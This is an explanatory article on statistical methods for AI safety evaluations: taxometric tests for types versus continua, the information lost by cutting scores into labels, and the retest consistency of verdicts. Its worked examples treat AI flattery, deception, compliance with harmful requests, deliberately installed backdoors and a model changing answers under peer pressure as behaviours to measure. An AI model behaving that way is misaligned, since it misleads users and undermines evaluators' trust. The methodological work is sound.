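| MAXCOV and MAXEIG | Association among indicators in each window | Peak | Flat |
| MAMBAC | Difference in averages at each cut | Peak | Bowl |
| L-Mode | Distribution of combined scores | Two humps | One hump |

Meehl chose between types and a continuum by checking whether procedures that work in different ways agreed, ideally on several sets of data. He didn't use significance tests to make this choice.

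### Replacing the eye with simulated data

For decades, researchers judged by eye which type of curve they had. They compared it with textbook examples made from artificial, normally distributed data, but real data are usually skewed or otherwise irregular. Toffalini and colleagues note that extreme skew can make a dimension look like a taxon. If most cases score near the bottom of every indicator, scores vary little there, so the covariance is close to zero. The covariance rises among the few high scorers, and the curve resembles the peak that a small taxon produces. Tests of harmful behaviour in AI models could easily have this problem, since most rollouts may get the lowest possible score.

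Researchers also made many choices about indicators, windows and procedures. Ruscio and Wang say that this subjectivity gave confirmation bias an outsized role. Someone who expected a type could see a peak in an ambiguous curve.

In 2007 Ruscio, Ruscio and Meron proposed a better standard of comparison. The analyst simulates two data sets, one with two groups and one with a dimension, that match the real data in sample size, skew and correlations. If skew distorts the real curve, it then distorts the simulated curves too. *Dimensional latent structure of internet gaming disorder symptoms*, a study of German adolescents, simulated 100,000 cases of each kind, drew 100 samples of the same size as the real one from each, and ran every sample through the same procedures as the real data.

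The comparison curve fit index (CCFI) expresses the result as a number:

CCFI = Fit_dim / (Fit_dim + Fit_cat)

Fit_dim is the root-mean-square distance between the real curve and the simulated dimensional curve, and Fit_cat is the same distance for the simulated categorical curve. Despite the names, a larger value of either means a worse fit. If the real curve is 0.12 from the dimensional curve and 0.03 from the categorical one, the index is 0.12 / 0.15 = 0.80.

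An index near 0 supports a dimension, an index near 1 supports a taxon, and 0.5 supports neither. Analysts usually average the index over several procedures and draw no conclusion if the average falls in a middle range, either 0.45 to 0.55 or 0.40 to 0.60. Ruscio and Wang report that the wider range eliminates most errors but leaves more cases undecided. In one set of simulations, the averaged index matched the true structure 99.4% of the time.

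The index only compares two explanations, and both can be poor. Distances of 0.40 and 0.10 also give 0.80, even though the real curve is then far from both simulated curves. Analysts therefore still need to look at the graphs. Ruscio and Wang show this with 600 artificial cases, a quarter of them in a taxon. The average index was a clear 0.89, but at its default settings L-Mode missed the second hump and put the taxon's share at 59%. After they moved the starting point of the search, the estimate fell to 26%.

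Real data can be much less clear. Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou (2025), in *On the structure of psychoeducational constructs*, analysed questionnaires from about 2,000 Greek secondary school students. Confidence in language learning had an average index of 0.18, which clearly supports a dimension. When they combined three kinds of achievement goal, MAMBAC gave 0.30, L-Mode 0.27 and MAXEIG 0.54. The average of 0.37 is below the middle range, but they called the structure ambiguous because the procedures disagreed. An evaluator who combined flattery, deception and rule-breaking in one test for a "misaligned" type could get a similarly unclear result.

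### Data requirements

Ruscio and Wang list these minimum requirements, although strength in one can partly make up for weakness in another:

| Property of the data | Requirement |
|---|---|
| Total cases | At least 300 |
| Cases in the suspected taxon | At least 50, and at least 10% of the sample |
| Indicators | At least 2 (3 for MAXEIG and L-Mode) |
| Ordered levels per indicator | At least 4 |
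| Validity of each indicator | d of at least 1.25 |
| Correlation between indicators within each group | No more than 0.30 |

Validity here means how well an indicator separates the two suspected groups. The statistic d measures this as the difference between the groups' averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups. In the flattery example, the averages differ by 4 points. If the standard deviation within each group is 2, d is 2, which is ample. If it is 4, d is 1, and the indicator is too weak.

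In *Persistently ambiguous*, a study of suicidal thoughts, this affected the choice of indicators. Two of the five items on one questionnaire, the frequency of the thoughts and control over them, had d values of 0.31 and −0.01, so the researchers dropped both and used the other three.

The limit on correlation within groups follows from Meehl's idea. If indicators are already strongly related within each type, mixing the types adds less to the association, and the peak is harder to see. The four-level requirement rules out yes-or-no labels, so an evaluator who stores only "flattering" or "not flattering" for each indicator can't run the test properly later.

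Checking validity requires a provisional division into groups, often made by cutting a scale. *The Latent Structure of Autistic Traits*, for example, assigned people who scored 32 or more on a questionnaire to the suspected taxon. The cut helps to determine the simulated categorical data, so a badly placed cut can weaken the comparison, but it doesn't settle the result.

### Results from studies of people

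*Categories versus dimensions in personality and psychopathology* (Haslam, Holland and Kuppens, 2011) reviewed 311 findings from 177 articles. The original researchers had reported a taxon in 38.9% of them. After adjusting for differences in method and other confounding factors, the reviewers estimated the true share at 14%. The most promising evidence concerned schizotypy (a personality pattern related to schizophrenia), substance use disorders and autism.

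A larger review, *Dimensions over categories* (Haslam, McGrath and colleagues, 2020), analysed 317 findings from 183 articles that used the comparison index. Of these, 240 supported a dimension, 53 supported a taxon and 24 were ambiguous. The reviewers describe the ratio of dimensional to taxonic findings as five to one. The estimated average index was 0.40.

They also examined 185 findings from 96 articles that hadn't used the index. Of these, 57.8% were taxonic, compared with 16.7% of the findings that used it. The reviewers report that, after controlling for subject area, studies using the index were 4.88 times as likely to find a dimension. This figure comes from a logistic model and is best read as an odds ratio, because about 42% of the findings without the index were non-taxonic, and a probability almost five times as high would exceed 100%.

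A separate review of 102 articles on personality found an even larger gap. Researchers reported types in 60 of 92 findings without simulated comparison data, but in only 4 of 102 findings with it. Differences in subject matter don't fully explain such gaps. For schizotypy alone, Haslam, McGrath and colleagues counted types in 29 of 33 findings without the index and in one of 11 with it.

The reviewers give two reasons to doubt that the index is biased against small taxa. Small taxa should be easier to detect in larger samples, but larger samples didn't produce more taxonic results. The average index for mental disorders was also almost the same in clinical samples (0.401), where the disorders are common, as in community samples (0.410).

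None of the 17 subject areas clearly supported taxa. Eating disorders, childhood disorders, substance use, other psychopathology and a miscellaneous group had averages slightly above 0.5, but every margin of error included 0.5. Among individual traits, the reviewers identified six psychological candidates: alcohol use disorder, intermittent explosive disorder, problem gambling, autism, suicide risk and pedophilia. The evidence for these is thin, since most had been independently replicated only once and the findings for pedophilia were split four to three.

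Toffalini and colleagues have since questioned the evidence for autism. Many of the studies that found a taxon recruited people with and without a diagnosis separately, then merged the samples. This can leave out people in the middle of the scale, creating a gap that doesn't exist in the population. When Toffalini and colleagues simulated a pure dimension and sampled it this way, the analysis consistently found a false taxon. Haslam, McGrath and colleagues had found no clear relation between merged samples and the index across their 317 findings, so the size of the effect in practice may vary. *Persistently ambiguous* also leaves the status of suicidal thoughts unresolved.

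Given these results, it is sensible to start by assuming that human traits vary continuously, but the same may not be true of AI dispositions. Ruscio and Wang explain that many causes adding up can produce a dimension, while a single decisive cause, or causes that have an effect only past some threshold, can produce types. Training can introduce a single decisive cause, as when someone deliberately installs a backdoor.

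### Latent class and mixture models

Latent class analysis is a more familiar way to look for types. The analyst chooses a number of classes, and the software estimates how common each class is and how likely its members are to give each answer. Latent profile analysis does the same with continuous scores, estimating an average for each class. Factor mixture models also allow people to differ by degree within each class. These methods can describe three or more types, while taxometric procedures compare a two-group model with a dimensional one.

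To choose the number of classes, analysts often fit several models and pick the one with the lowest Bayesian information criterion:

BIC = −2L + m ln N

L is the logarithm of the probability of the data under the fitted model, m is the number of quantities the model estimates, and N is the number of cases. Adding classes improves the fit, and the second term penalises the extra complexity.

A low value doesn't prove that the classes are real, because a class model and a factor model can fit the same data. For example, suppose two equally common types average 2 and 6 on each of several indicators, with no association within types. The covariance between any two indicators is 0.5 × 0.5 × 4 × 4 = 4. A single continuous dimension with a variance of 4 gives the same covariance if every indicator averages 4 and rises one point for each point on the dimension. The averages are then the same too,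 and the right amount of noise makes the variances match. An analysis that uses only these quantities can't distinguish the two structures. MAXCOV can distinguish them because it measures how the covariance changes from window to window.

Stamovlasis and Vaiopoulou argue more generally that many continuous models have statistically equivalent class or mixture models. Toffalini and colleagues add that clustering methods impose categories without testing whether they exist, and that common methods find too many clusters in realistic simulated data.

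The number of classes can also change from sample to sample. *Using the Multidimensional AIMES to Estimate Connection-to-Nature in an Australian Population* split its data in two, and the analysis favoured two classes in one half and three in the other. Such classes may still be useful for describing a population, but the researchers would need other evidence to claim that the classes are natural types.

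### Applying the tests to AI models

Nobody appears to have published a taxometric analysis of language models. The closest work is a latent profile analysis by Li, Li and Wan (2025), in *Analyzing Cognitive Differences Among Large Language Models*. They had 28 models respond on a five-point scale to 640 statements about authority, equality, individualism and fate. They sorted nine of the models into six "personas", such as "Disillusioned Egalitarian" and "Detached Analyst", and interpreted these as coherent worldviews instead of points along a spectrum.

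The analysis can't support that interpretation. The search considered only two to six classes, so it could not have found just one, and it selected the maximum of six. Three of the six personas contain only one model each. Fitting six classes on four scales requires 29 estimates (24 averages and five class shares), plus any variances, from only 36 scores. Llama 3.3 has the same persona as DeepSeek-V3 but is about as close to GPT-4o, which has a different one.

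The nine models also gave similar answers, with averages that differed by no more than about half a point on any scale. When the researchers told Gemma 3 that none of its five peers agreed with it, its individualism score fell from 4.06 to 2.98, a bigger change than any original difference between models.

To test properly whether a disposition comes in types, researchers would first have to define a case. If each case is a model, the test can show whether models come in types. If each is a training run, it can show whether the same training process leads to distinct outcomes, as some researchers have reported for runs that differ only in random seed. If each is a rollout, it can show whether conversations come in types.

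Rollouts can come in types even when models vary by degree. Suppose every rollout is either a clear refusal or full compliance with a harmful request, but the models comply at different rates, such as 5%, 20%, 45% and 70%. Finding two types of rollout wouldn't justify dividing these models into safe and unsafe.

Sample size is the main obstacle when the cases are models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report--Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) covers 25 models from 17 developers, far fewer than the 300 cases that taxometric analysis needs. The researchers ran the questionnaire 30 times on each model, which makes each model's average more precise but doesn't increase the number of cases.

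Public fine-tuned versions could increase the number, but many share a base model and training data. Seven of Li and colleagues' 28 models were different sizes of Qwen2.5. If the members of a family share a habit, the analysis may find a "type" that is really just the family. A formula from survey statistics gives a rough idea of how much information related cases provide:

effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ)

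Here n is the number of models, m is the number in each family and ρ is the correlation between members of a family. With 300 models in ten families of 30 and a correlation of 0.5, the effective number is 300 / 15.5, or about 19. The formula applies to estimating an average, so it is only a guide here, but it shows that many related models may add little information. An evaluator can also repeat the analysis with one family left out each time, as the study of 25 models did for some of its results.

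Finding suitable indicators is difficult too. *Your LLM, Your Style* (2026) cites evidence that human personality scales often don't have the same structure in language models, so evaluators can't assume that items that correlate in people will also correlate in models. Kriegmair warns in *Machine individuality* (2026) that apparent differences between models may reflect response styles, such as a tendency to agree with any statement. *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact* (2026) bases the conclusion in its title on an analysis of dozens of models.

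A habit of agreeing would raise every indicator that counts agreement, which would create correlation within the suspected groups. If only some models had the habit, the analysis could identify them as a taxon. A judge model can cause a similar problem if a reply's appealing tone leads it to score the reply leniently for both flattery and dishonesty. Using separate scenarios and judges for each indicator would therefore be safer.

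Evaluators also have to avoid building the types into the sample. Combining 200 ordinary models with 100 fine-tuned on harmful data would repeat the mistake of merging patients with healthy volunteers. Even if harmful data moved models smoothly along a scale, leaving out models trained on intermediate amounts of it could create a gap in the scores.

Training runs are probably the most practical cases. A team could fine-tune a small open model several hundred times, varying the random seed and drawing the share of harmful data from a continuous range, then measure four or more indicators in each run and compare the curves with simulated ones. A clear taxon would be evidence that this training process produces distinct outcomes in this base model. It wouldn't show that models from different developers fall into the same types.

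## Calculating how much information a cut discards

Cutting a continuous trait into categories always discards information, and if the scores follow a bell curve, a short formula gives the amount. Cohen (1983) presented the formula in *The Cost of Dichotomization* for psychologists, many of whom routinely cut their scales. Cohen suspected that this habit was left over from the days when researchers did their statistics by hand.

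### Deriving the formula

Suppose a developer wants to know whether flattery leaves users with false beliefs. For each rollout, the developer has a flattery score X and a measure Y of how wrong the simulated user's beliefs are by the end. To simplify the algebra, let X and Y each have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1, and let r be their correlation. The developer then replaces X with a label D, which is 1 for the share p of rollouts beyond the cut and 0 for the rest.

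The correlation between X and D is their covariance divided by both standard deviations. X has a standard deviation of 1, and a label that equals 1 in a share p of cases has a standard deviation of √(p(1 − p)). Because X averages 0, the covariance is just the average of X × D, which adds up the values of X beyond the cut and ignores the rest. For a bell curve this sum equals h, the height of the curve at the cut. Therefore

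correlation between X and D = h / √(p(1 − p))

If Y depends on X in a straight line, it equals rX plus some independent noise. The label is calculated from X alone, so it has no relation to the noise, and its correlation with Y is

r × h / √(p(1 − p))

For a cut at the median, h is 0.399 and p is 0.5, so the multiplier is 0.798. A correlation of 0.40 between flattery and false beliefs would shrink to 0.32.

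The square of the multiplier is the share of information that the cut keeps. The number of cases needed to detect a weak correlation is roughly proportional to 1/r². With a multiplier of 0.798, whose square is 0.64, 100 rollouts with labels therefore give about as much information as 64 rollouts with scores.

| Share beyond the cut | Cut's distance above the average (standard deviations) | Correlation multiplied by | Information kept |
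|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0 | 0.798 | 64% |
| 31% | 0.50 | 0.762 | 58% |
| 16% | 1.00 | 0.662 | 44% |
| 10% | 1.28 | 0.585 | 34% |
| 5% | 1.64 | 0.473 | 22% |
| 1% | 2.33 | 0.268 | 7% |

The bottom row matters most for safety testing, because evaluators who worry about rare, severe behaviour put their cuts far out on the scale. If 1% of rollouts lie beyond the cut, labelling 100 rollouts gives about as much information as seven scores. Typically 99 of the rollouts get the same label, and there is a 37% chance that all 100 do. The scores might show that the model's ordinary replies have become noticeably more flattering since the last version, while the labels show almost no change.

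If the developer also cuts Y, reducing the user's beliefs to "misled" or "not misled", the correlation falls further. With both cuts at the median, it becomes 2 arcsin(r)/π, so 0.40 falls to 0.26. Cohen had applied the 0.798 twice, which is close for weak correlations but exaggerates the loss for strong ones. MacCallum, Zhang and colleagues (2002) point out this error in a footnote in *On the Practice of Dichotomization of Quantitative Variables*.

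### How many rollouts a comparison needs

The same multiplier works when the developer compares two models and cuts the outcome, at least for small differences. Suppose their average flattery scores differ by 0.3 standard deviations. If scores have a standard deviation of 2 points, that is a gap of 0.6 points on the ten-point scale. The developer wants an 80% chance of detecting the gap (80% power) and accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm when there is none. The standard formula, where d is the gap in standard deviations, gives

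rollouts per model = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² / d² = 15.7 / 0.09 ≈ 174

The 1.96 comes from the 5% risk of a false alarm and the 0.84 from the 80% power. Dividing 174 by the share of information kept gives the number needed after a cut.

| What the developer records | How the difference appears | Rollouts per model |
|---|---|---|
| Full score | Averages 0.3 standard deviations apart | 174 |
| Label, cut at the median | 44% against 56% | 273 |
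| Label, cut that 10% exceed | 8% against 13% | About 510 |
| Label, cut that 1% exceed | 0.7% against 1.5% | About 2,400 |

The sample sizes Cohen gives for correlations rise in the same proportion. Detecting a correlation of 0.30 takes 84 cases with the full scale and 133 after a median cut.

AI researchers already do this kind of calculation for pass-or-fail tests. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) calculates how many full runs through a benchmark are needed to detect an improvement. An agent's success rate typically varied between runs with a standard deviation of 1.5 percentage points. With that much variation, detecting a 2-point improvement takes nine runs per agent at 80% power and 15 at 95%.

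These sample sizes assume that errors average out over many rollouts, but some don't. A judge model may favor one system's style, and scoring more transcripts won't remove that bias. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (Anand, 2026) shows that with a single judge, this bias makes the reliability of a comparison level off below 1, regardless of the number of test items. Asking the judge which of two responses is better, in both presentation orders, nearly removed the problem, with reliability leveling off at 0.986. A developer that needs 2,400 rollouts should therefore check the judge for this bias before running them.

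In *Signal and Noise* (2025), Heineman, Hofmann and colleagues measured how much a graded metric improves tests of capability. They divided the spread of scores between models by the fluctuation in a single model's score late in training. Replacing right-or-wrong scoring with a continuous measure based on the probability the model gives to the correct answer raised this ratio from 1.2 to 7.0 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, and from 2.0 to 41.8 on MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. On 90% of the benchmarks, the continuous measure also made small models' results a better guide to which of two large models would do better. Removing the cut probably doesn't account for all of the improvement, because giving a high probability to a reference answer is somewhat different from producing a correct one.

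### What a few more categories recover

An evaluator who can't report a full score can still use more than two labels. Cox (1957) asked how to sort a normally distributed variable into a small number of groups while keeping as much information as possible. *Optimal Grouping, Spacing, Stratification and Piecewise Constant Approximation* (Eubank, 1982) explains that the loss in Cox's problem is proportional to the variation left inside the groups. Engineers face the same problem when they convert a continuous signal into a few digital levels, and Max (1960), in *Quantizing for Minimum Distortion*, used a computer to find the best boundaries. The table applies these results to the flattery comparison.

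| Groups | Share of rollouts in each group | Information kept | Rollouts per model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50%, 50% | 64% | 273 |
| 3 | 27%, 46%, 27% | 81% | 215 |
| 4 | 16%, 34%, 34%, 16% | 88% | 197 |
| 5 | 11%, 24%, 30%, 24%, 11% | 92% | 189 |

Using three groups instead of two recovers almost half of the information that a median cut loses, and using five recovers more than three quarters. These figures assume that the analyst gives each group its average score and places the boundaries where they preserve the most information. Severity grades often use other boundaries. If "moderate" starts at the top 10% of rollouts and "severe" at the top 1%, the three grades keep only 35% of the information, compared with 34% for the "moderate" boundary alone. The "severe" boundary therefore adds little to the measurement of the general tendency, though it may still be worth having because people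 may need to know about severe cases specifically.

Some researchers instead compare the top third of cases with the bottom third and discard the middle. The psychologist Gary McClelland, in a reply collected in East Carolina University's *Dichotomizing Continuous Variables*, calculated that this keeps 79% of the information. Treating the middle third as a separate group also keeps 79% and lets the evaluator check whether the middle behaves as expected.

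### The loss in a single sample and in a clinical trial

The formula describes large populations, and a single sample can lose more or less. MacCallum and colleagues drew 50 artificial cases from a population in which two variables had a correlation of 0.40. The correlation in the sample was 0.30 and statistically significant (t = 2.19, p = 0.03). After they cut one variable at the median, it was 0.21 and no longer significant (t = 1.47, p = 0.15). When they cut the other variable too, 13 cases were high on both, 13 were low on both, and 12 were in each of the two mixed groups, so almost no relation remained.

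This sample was a little unlucky, but the expected loss was also large. In samples of 50 from that population, cutting at the median lowers the power from 0.84 to 0.63. Uncut data would give the same power with 32 cases, so the cut is equivalent to throwing away 18 of the 50.

*The cost of dichotomising continuous variables* (Altman and Royston, 2006) gives a medical example. Bilirubin, a substance that builds up in the blood when the liver is failing, helps predict outcomes for patients with primary biliary cirrhosis, a liver disease. A model that used bilirubin as a continuous variable explained 31% more of the variability in the data than one that split it at the median. For a single normally distributed predictor with a straight-line effect, the formula implies a gain of 57% (1 divided by 0.637 is 1.57). The gain in the real data was smaller but still considerable, and it required no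 extra patients or blood tests.

### Choosing the cut after seeing the results

The calculations so far assume that the evaluator fixed the cut in advance. Evaluators are often tempted to try several cuts and keep the one that gives the clearest result. A scale from 1 to 10 has nine possible cuts. If two models are identical and the test at each cut has a 5% risk of a false alarm, nine independent tests would produce at least one false alarm 37% of the time. Tests at neighbouring cuts share most of their data, so the actual risk is lower, but still well above 5%.

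The reported difference is also too large on average, because the winning cut is partly the one where chance pushed the models furthest apart, and the usual margin of error around that difference is too narrow. Altman and Royston say that nobody should ever use this strategy. *Dichotomizing continuous predictors in multiple regression* (2006), the source of the bilirubin example, warns of "serious bias" from such cuts. According to a statistics page from Vanderbilt University Medical Center, different cuts can produce both positive and negative associations, so on some data an analyst can even choose the direction of the result.

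Altman and Royston prefer an established cut, a round number or the sample median to searching for a cut. But the median changes from study to study, so "above the median for flattery" would mean something different for next year's models than for this year's. A developer with a written scoring guide can avoid both the search and the shifting median by deciding, before running any tests, which description on the scale counts as flattery.

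Even without a search for the best cut point, cutting a variable can raise a correlation by chance. MacCallum and colleagues simulated 10,000 samples of 50 cases from a population with a correlation of 0.30. Cutting one variable at the median raised the correlation in 24% of them. With samples of 300, this happened in 4%. Researchers therefore shouldn't take a stronger result after cutting as evidence that the cut was right.

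### The case for cutting anyway

Researchers have kept cutting their scales despite this. MacCallum and colleagues reviewed 958 articles published in three psychology journals from 1998 to 2000 and found 110 that cut at least one continuous measure. Only about a fifth of those gave a reason.

In *A Conceptual and Empirical Examination of Justifications for Dichotomization* (2009), DeCoster, Iselin and Gallucci asked 66 researchers who had published analyses of cut scores why they had cut them. They also asked 53 people who had published in a methods journal when cut scores might work better than continuous ones. Some respondents said that two groups are easier to analyse and present, and some said that their theories were about groups. DeCoster and colleagues then tested many of these reasons with simulations. Continuous scores did better in most situations and never substantially worse,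 although cut scores did equally well or better in some.

MacCallum and colleagues found that cutting a noisy score into high and low makes it less reliable. When they cut a simulated measure at the median, its reliability dropped from 0.80 to between 0.50 and 0.60, depending on how they defined the true score. This contradicts another defence of cutting, that a score may be too noisy to trust in detail but good enough to separate high from low.

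Iacobucci, Posavac and colleagues (2015) defend the median split more carefully in *Toward a more nuanced understanding of the statistical properties of a median split*. They accept that it weakens the measured effect, but say that researchers can compensate with a larger sample. A more serious objection is that cutting two correlated predictors can produce false effects. They reply that researchers usually cut only one, and that in an experiment with random assignment it should be unrelated to the others. They ran simulations across 375 combinations of sample size and correlation, and concluded that a median split is legitimate when only one predictor is cut and it is unrelated to the others.

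Iacobucci and colleagues have a point that false effects are unlikely when a developer randomly assigns prompts, measures one trait of the simulated users and splits that trait at the median. But they also say that missed effects pose no material risk to science, because journals don't publish studies on the strength of null results. That reasoning fails for safety tests, where people do act on null results. A developer can decide to release a model because a test found no difference from the previous one, and a test weakened by a cut is more likely to give that result. Using a larger sample to make up for the cut also means paying for 273 rollouts instead of 174.

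Researchers can also present results simply without cutting the scale. *Gary McClelland agrees with me that dichotomizing continuous variables is a bad idea* (Gelman, 2015) includes a letter in which McClelland explains how to report a high group and a low group from an uncut analysis. Suppose each extra point of flattery goes with 4 more user errors per 100 conversations, and the more flattering half of rollouts averages 3 points above the other half. The developer can then report that the more flattering half goes with 12 more errors per 100 conversations. This is as easy to read as a result from a split, but the estimate is more precise.

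Streiner (2002), in *Breaking up is Hard to Do*, mostly criticizes cutting but allows it when a variable is highly skewed or its relation to another variable isn't a straight line. Other critics dispute both exceptions. McClelland says splitting is a bad idea even for very skewed predictors. MacCallum and colleagues prefer to fit a curve when the relation is curved, because two groups can show only that one average is higher than the other. For example, if moderate warmth helped users but coldness and gushing both harmed them, a median split might show no effect.

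Unlike a cut on a curve, a cut placed at a step keeps nearly all the information, as it did with the humidifier questions. A true type can justify a cut for a similar reason, if there is independent evidence for the type. MacCallum and colleagues also allow cuts for counts with many zeros. When asked how many cigarettes they smoke a day, most people say none, so "smoker" and "non-smoker" are sensible groups, although the labels lose the difference between one cigarette and forty.

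### When most rollouts score 1

Scores for bad behaviour often look more like the cigarette counts than like a bell curve. Cohen thought that departures from normality would usually raise the multipliers by no more than 15%, but was writing about typical data in the behavioural sciences. In a safety test, nearly every rollout may get the lowest score and a handful may get a 9. The evaluator can then drop the assumption about the curve's shape and use

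information kept = p(1 − p) × (M₁ − M₀)² / V

where M₁ is the average score beyond the cut, M₀ is the average of the other scores and V is the variance of all the scores. For a bell curve this gives the same percentages as before.

Suppose that out of 100 rollouts, 90 score 1, five score 2, one scores 3 and four score 9. With the cut at 7, M₁ is 9, M₀ is 1.07 and V is 2.50, so the label keeps 97% of the information. The bell-curve formula would have given 19% for a cut with 4% of the scores beyond it. Almost all the variation in these scores comes from the gap between the four bad rollouts and the rest, which the label preserves. Any cut from 4 to 9 would give the same result, because it would pick out the same four rollouts.

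The calculation has to include all the models being compared. In the invented example, Models A and B each had only two different scores, one on each side of the cut, so for either model alone the label keeps 100% of the information. Pooling their 200 rollouts lowers the figure to 31%, because the cut at 7 puts Model A's 1s and Model B's 6s in the same group.

For scores like these, an exceedance rate can even be the better summary. Suppose one model behaves badly in 4% of rollouts and another in 8%, every bad rollout scores 9, and all the others score 1. Detecting the difference at 80% power then takes about 550 rollouts per model, whether the developer compares rates or averages. If the judge instead gives half of the harmless rollouts a 3 for something unrelated to flattery, such as a cheerful tone, comparing averages takes about 740 rollouts per model because the irrelevant variation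 adds noise. Comparing rates still takes about 550. The rate also shows how often the bad behaviour happens, which an average of 1.32 doesn't.

Even 550 rollouts is a lot, and choosing a different summary won't reduce the number much, because the information about a rare event lies in the few rollouts where it occurs. The rate is a good summary only if the rollouts below the cut are harmless, which Model B's 6s are not.

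## Estimating how often a verdict would change on retesting

Cutting a scale also makes results harder to reproduce, because a model near the cut can get a different grade when it is retested. The table shows how often this happens if the developer uses 100 fresh scenarios for each test and grades a model "high" when more than 15 rollouts count as flattering.

| Model's long-run rate | Chance of "high" in one test | Chance that two tests disagree |
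|---|---|---|
| 8% | 1% | 1% |
| 12% | 14% | 24% |
| 15% | 43% | 49% |
| 20% | 87% | 22% |
| 30% | Over 99% | Under 1% |

If a model has probability q of being graded high on one test, two tests will give different grades with probability 2q(1 − q). For the model at 12%, q is 0.14, so this probability is 2 × 0.14 × 0.86 = 0.24. Errors are most common near the cut because ordinary chance variation is enough to change a model's grade there. A model at 8% averages eight flattering rollouts and would need twice as many to be graded high.

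Classification consistency, the probability that two tests give the same label, is therefore 76% for the model at 12% and 99% for the model at 8%. For a group of models, it is the average of the models' probabilities, so it is higher when fewer models are near the cut.

### The formula for a cut at the average

If a group's scores follow a bell curve and the cut is at the average, classification consistency depends only on the reliability r:

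classification consistency = 1/2 + arcsin(r)/π

A plot of each case's first score against its second shows why. The two cuts divide the plot into quarters, and the label changes in two of them. With a reliability of 0, the cloud of points is round and half of the labels change. As reliability rises, the cloud narrows toward the diagonal. Stretching the plot until the cloud is round again turns the two quarters where the label changes into wedges, each with an angle of arccos(r), where r is the reliability. Because the cloud is now round, each wedge's share of the cases equals its share of the full circle. At a reliability of 0.8, each wedge measures 36.9°, so together they contain 73.7/360 of the cases, or 20.5%.

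| Reliability | Labels that stay the same | Labels that change |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 67% | 33% |
| 0.70 | 75% | 25% |
| 0.80 | 80% | 20% |
| 0.90 | 86% | 14% |
| 0.95 | 90% | 10% |

At a reliability of 0.8, which researchers often regard as good, about one verdict in five changes on retesting, and at 0.95 one in ten still does.

The reliability in this formula depends on both the test and the group of cases being tested. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, simulated a judge that made mistakes on 4.72% of its verdicts. A standard reliability coefficient for its scores was 0.01 when the answers were all of similar quality and 0.68 when they varied widely. Similarly, a flattery test that is reliable across thirty very different models may be much less reliable across five similar ones.

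### What a retest repeats

An evaluator can estimate a test's consistency from a single run. Zhu uses a simple version of the Livingston–Lewis procedure, which educational testers developed for exams. The procedure treats the checklist items as a sample from all the items someone might have written. The analyst estimates how the true proportions of satisfied items are distributed, calculates the probability π of a pass for each proportion, and averages π² + (1 − π)². The first table uses this calculation, with 0.14² + 0.86² = 0.76.

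Zhu applied a related measure to 180 short science answers that Claude Haiku 4.5 had judged against ten-item checklists. It is the probability that an answer's label matches the one it would get from its true proportion of items met. With a pass mark of five, the probability was 0.81. With perfectly accurate judging it was still only 0.78, because even a perfect judge has just ten items to go on. Haiku's verdicts matched the correct ones 93% of the time, so the choice of checklist items was a bigger source of uncertainty than the judge.

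Evaluators of dispositions have to make a similar distinction between kinds of retest. Rescoring the same transcripts measures only how much the judge's scores vary. Running the same scenarios again adds variation in the tested model's behavior, and writing new scenarios also adds variation from the choice of scenarios.

### Rare labels and kappa

The arcsin formula doesn't apply when the cut is far from the average, as it usually is for severe behaviour. The next table shows cuts farther and farther from the average, with the reliability still at 0.8.

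| Share beyond the cut | Labels that stay the same | Agreement expected by chance | Kappa | "Bad" labels repeated on retest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 80% | 50% | 0.59 | 80% |
| 16% | 88% | 73% | 0.54 | 62% |
| 10% | 91% | 82% | 0.51 | 56% |
| 5% | 95% | 91% | 0.47 | 50% |
| 1% | 99% | 98% | 0.37 | 38% |

Agreement rises to 99% although the measurement is no better, because few cases lie near the cut and nearly everything gets the harmless label both times. Two tests that handed out labels at random in the same proportions would agree 98% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

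kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means no more than chance. Kappa depends on how common the behaviour is as well as on the test's reliability, so it falls from 0.59 to 0.37 in the table even though the reliability stays the same. Kappas for common and rare behaviours therefore aren't directly comparable. The last column is easier to interpret. If 1% of cases lie beyond the cut, only 38% of those labelled bad the first time get that label again.

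*Seven reasons why binary diagnostic categories should be replaced* (Lahey, Tiemeier and Krueger, 2022) describes a study of childhood depression that shows the same pattern. Parents of 288 children rated nine symptoms from 0 to 3, twice, 7 to 14 days apart. The total scores had a reliability of 0.83. Reducing each rating to "symptom" or "no symptom" lowered the reliability to 0.74. The diagnosis had a kappa of 0.44. Only 34.6% of the children who had the diagnosis the first time still had it the second time, while 98.8% of those without it were still without it.

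Those percentages fit 259 of 262 children repeating a negative result and 9 of 26 repeating a positive one. Overall agreement would then be 93%, even though most of the positive results did not repeat. Some children may have improved within the two weeks, so not every change was necessarily an error.

Correcting for chance agreement also matters when two judges label the same material. In *The Instability of Safety*, Larsen (2025) had Llama 3.1 70B and Claude 3.5 Haiku sort about 35,000 responses to harmful requests into refusals, partial answers and compliance. The two models agreed on 89.1% of the responses. But both labeled at least 80% of them as refusals, so chance alone would produce about 71% agreement. Kappa, which corrects for this, was 0.62.

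### Retests of diagnoses and personality types

The depression study belongs to a much larger literature. *The reliability and validity of discrete and continuous measures of psychopathology* (Markon, Chmielewski and Miller, 2011) combined 58 studies with 59,575 participants in two meta-analyses. It estimated that using a continuous measure instead of a discrete one raises reliability by 15% and validity (how strongly a measure relates to the things it should relate to) by 37%. There was little sign of exceptions for any type of sample or disorder, and the gain is enough to nearly halve the number of participants a typical study needs.

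The size of the gain is plausible. Under the formula for information loss, a correlation rises by about 37% when a researcher uses the full scale instead of cutting it at a point that a quarter of the cases exceed.

The loss can be larger. *Prospective memory, retrospective memory, and individual differences in cognitive abilities* compares two ways of scoring how well people remember to do a planned task. Two continuous assessments correlated at 0.50, and two yes-or-no assessments at only 0.11. On average, participants succeeded on 21% of the yes-or-no assessments. Cutting a bell curve at that point would reduce a correlation of 0.50 to about 0.30, so the yes-or-no assessments had other problems too.

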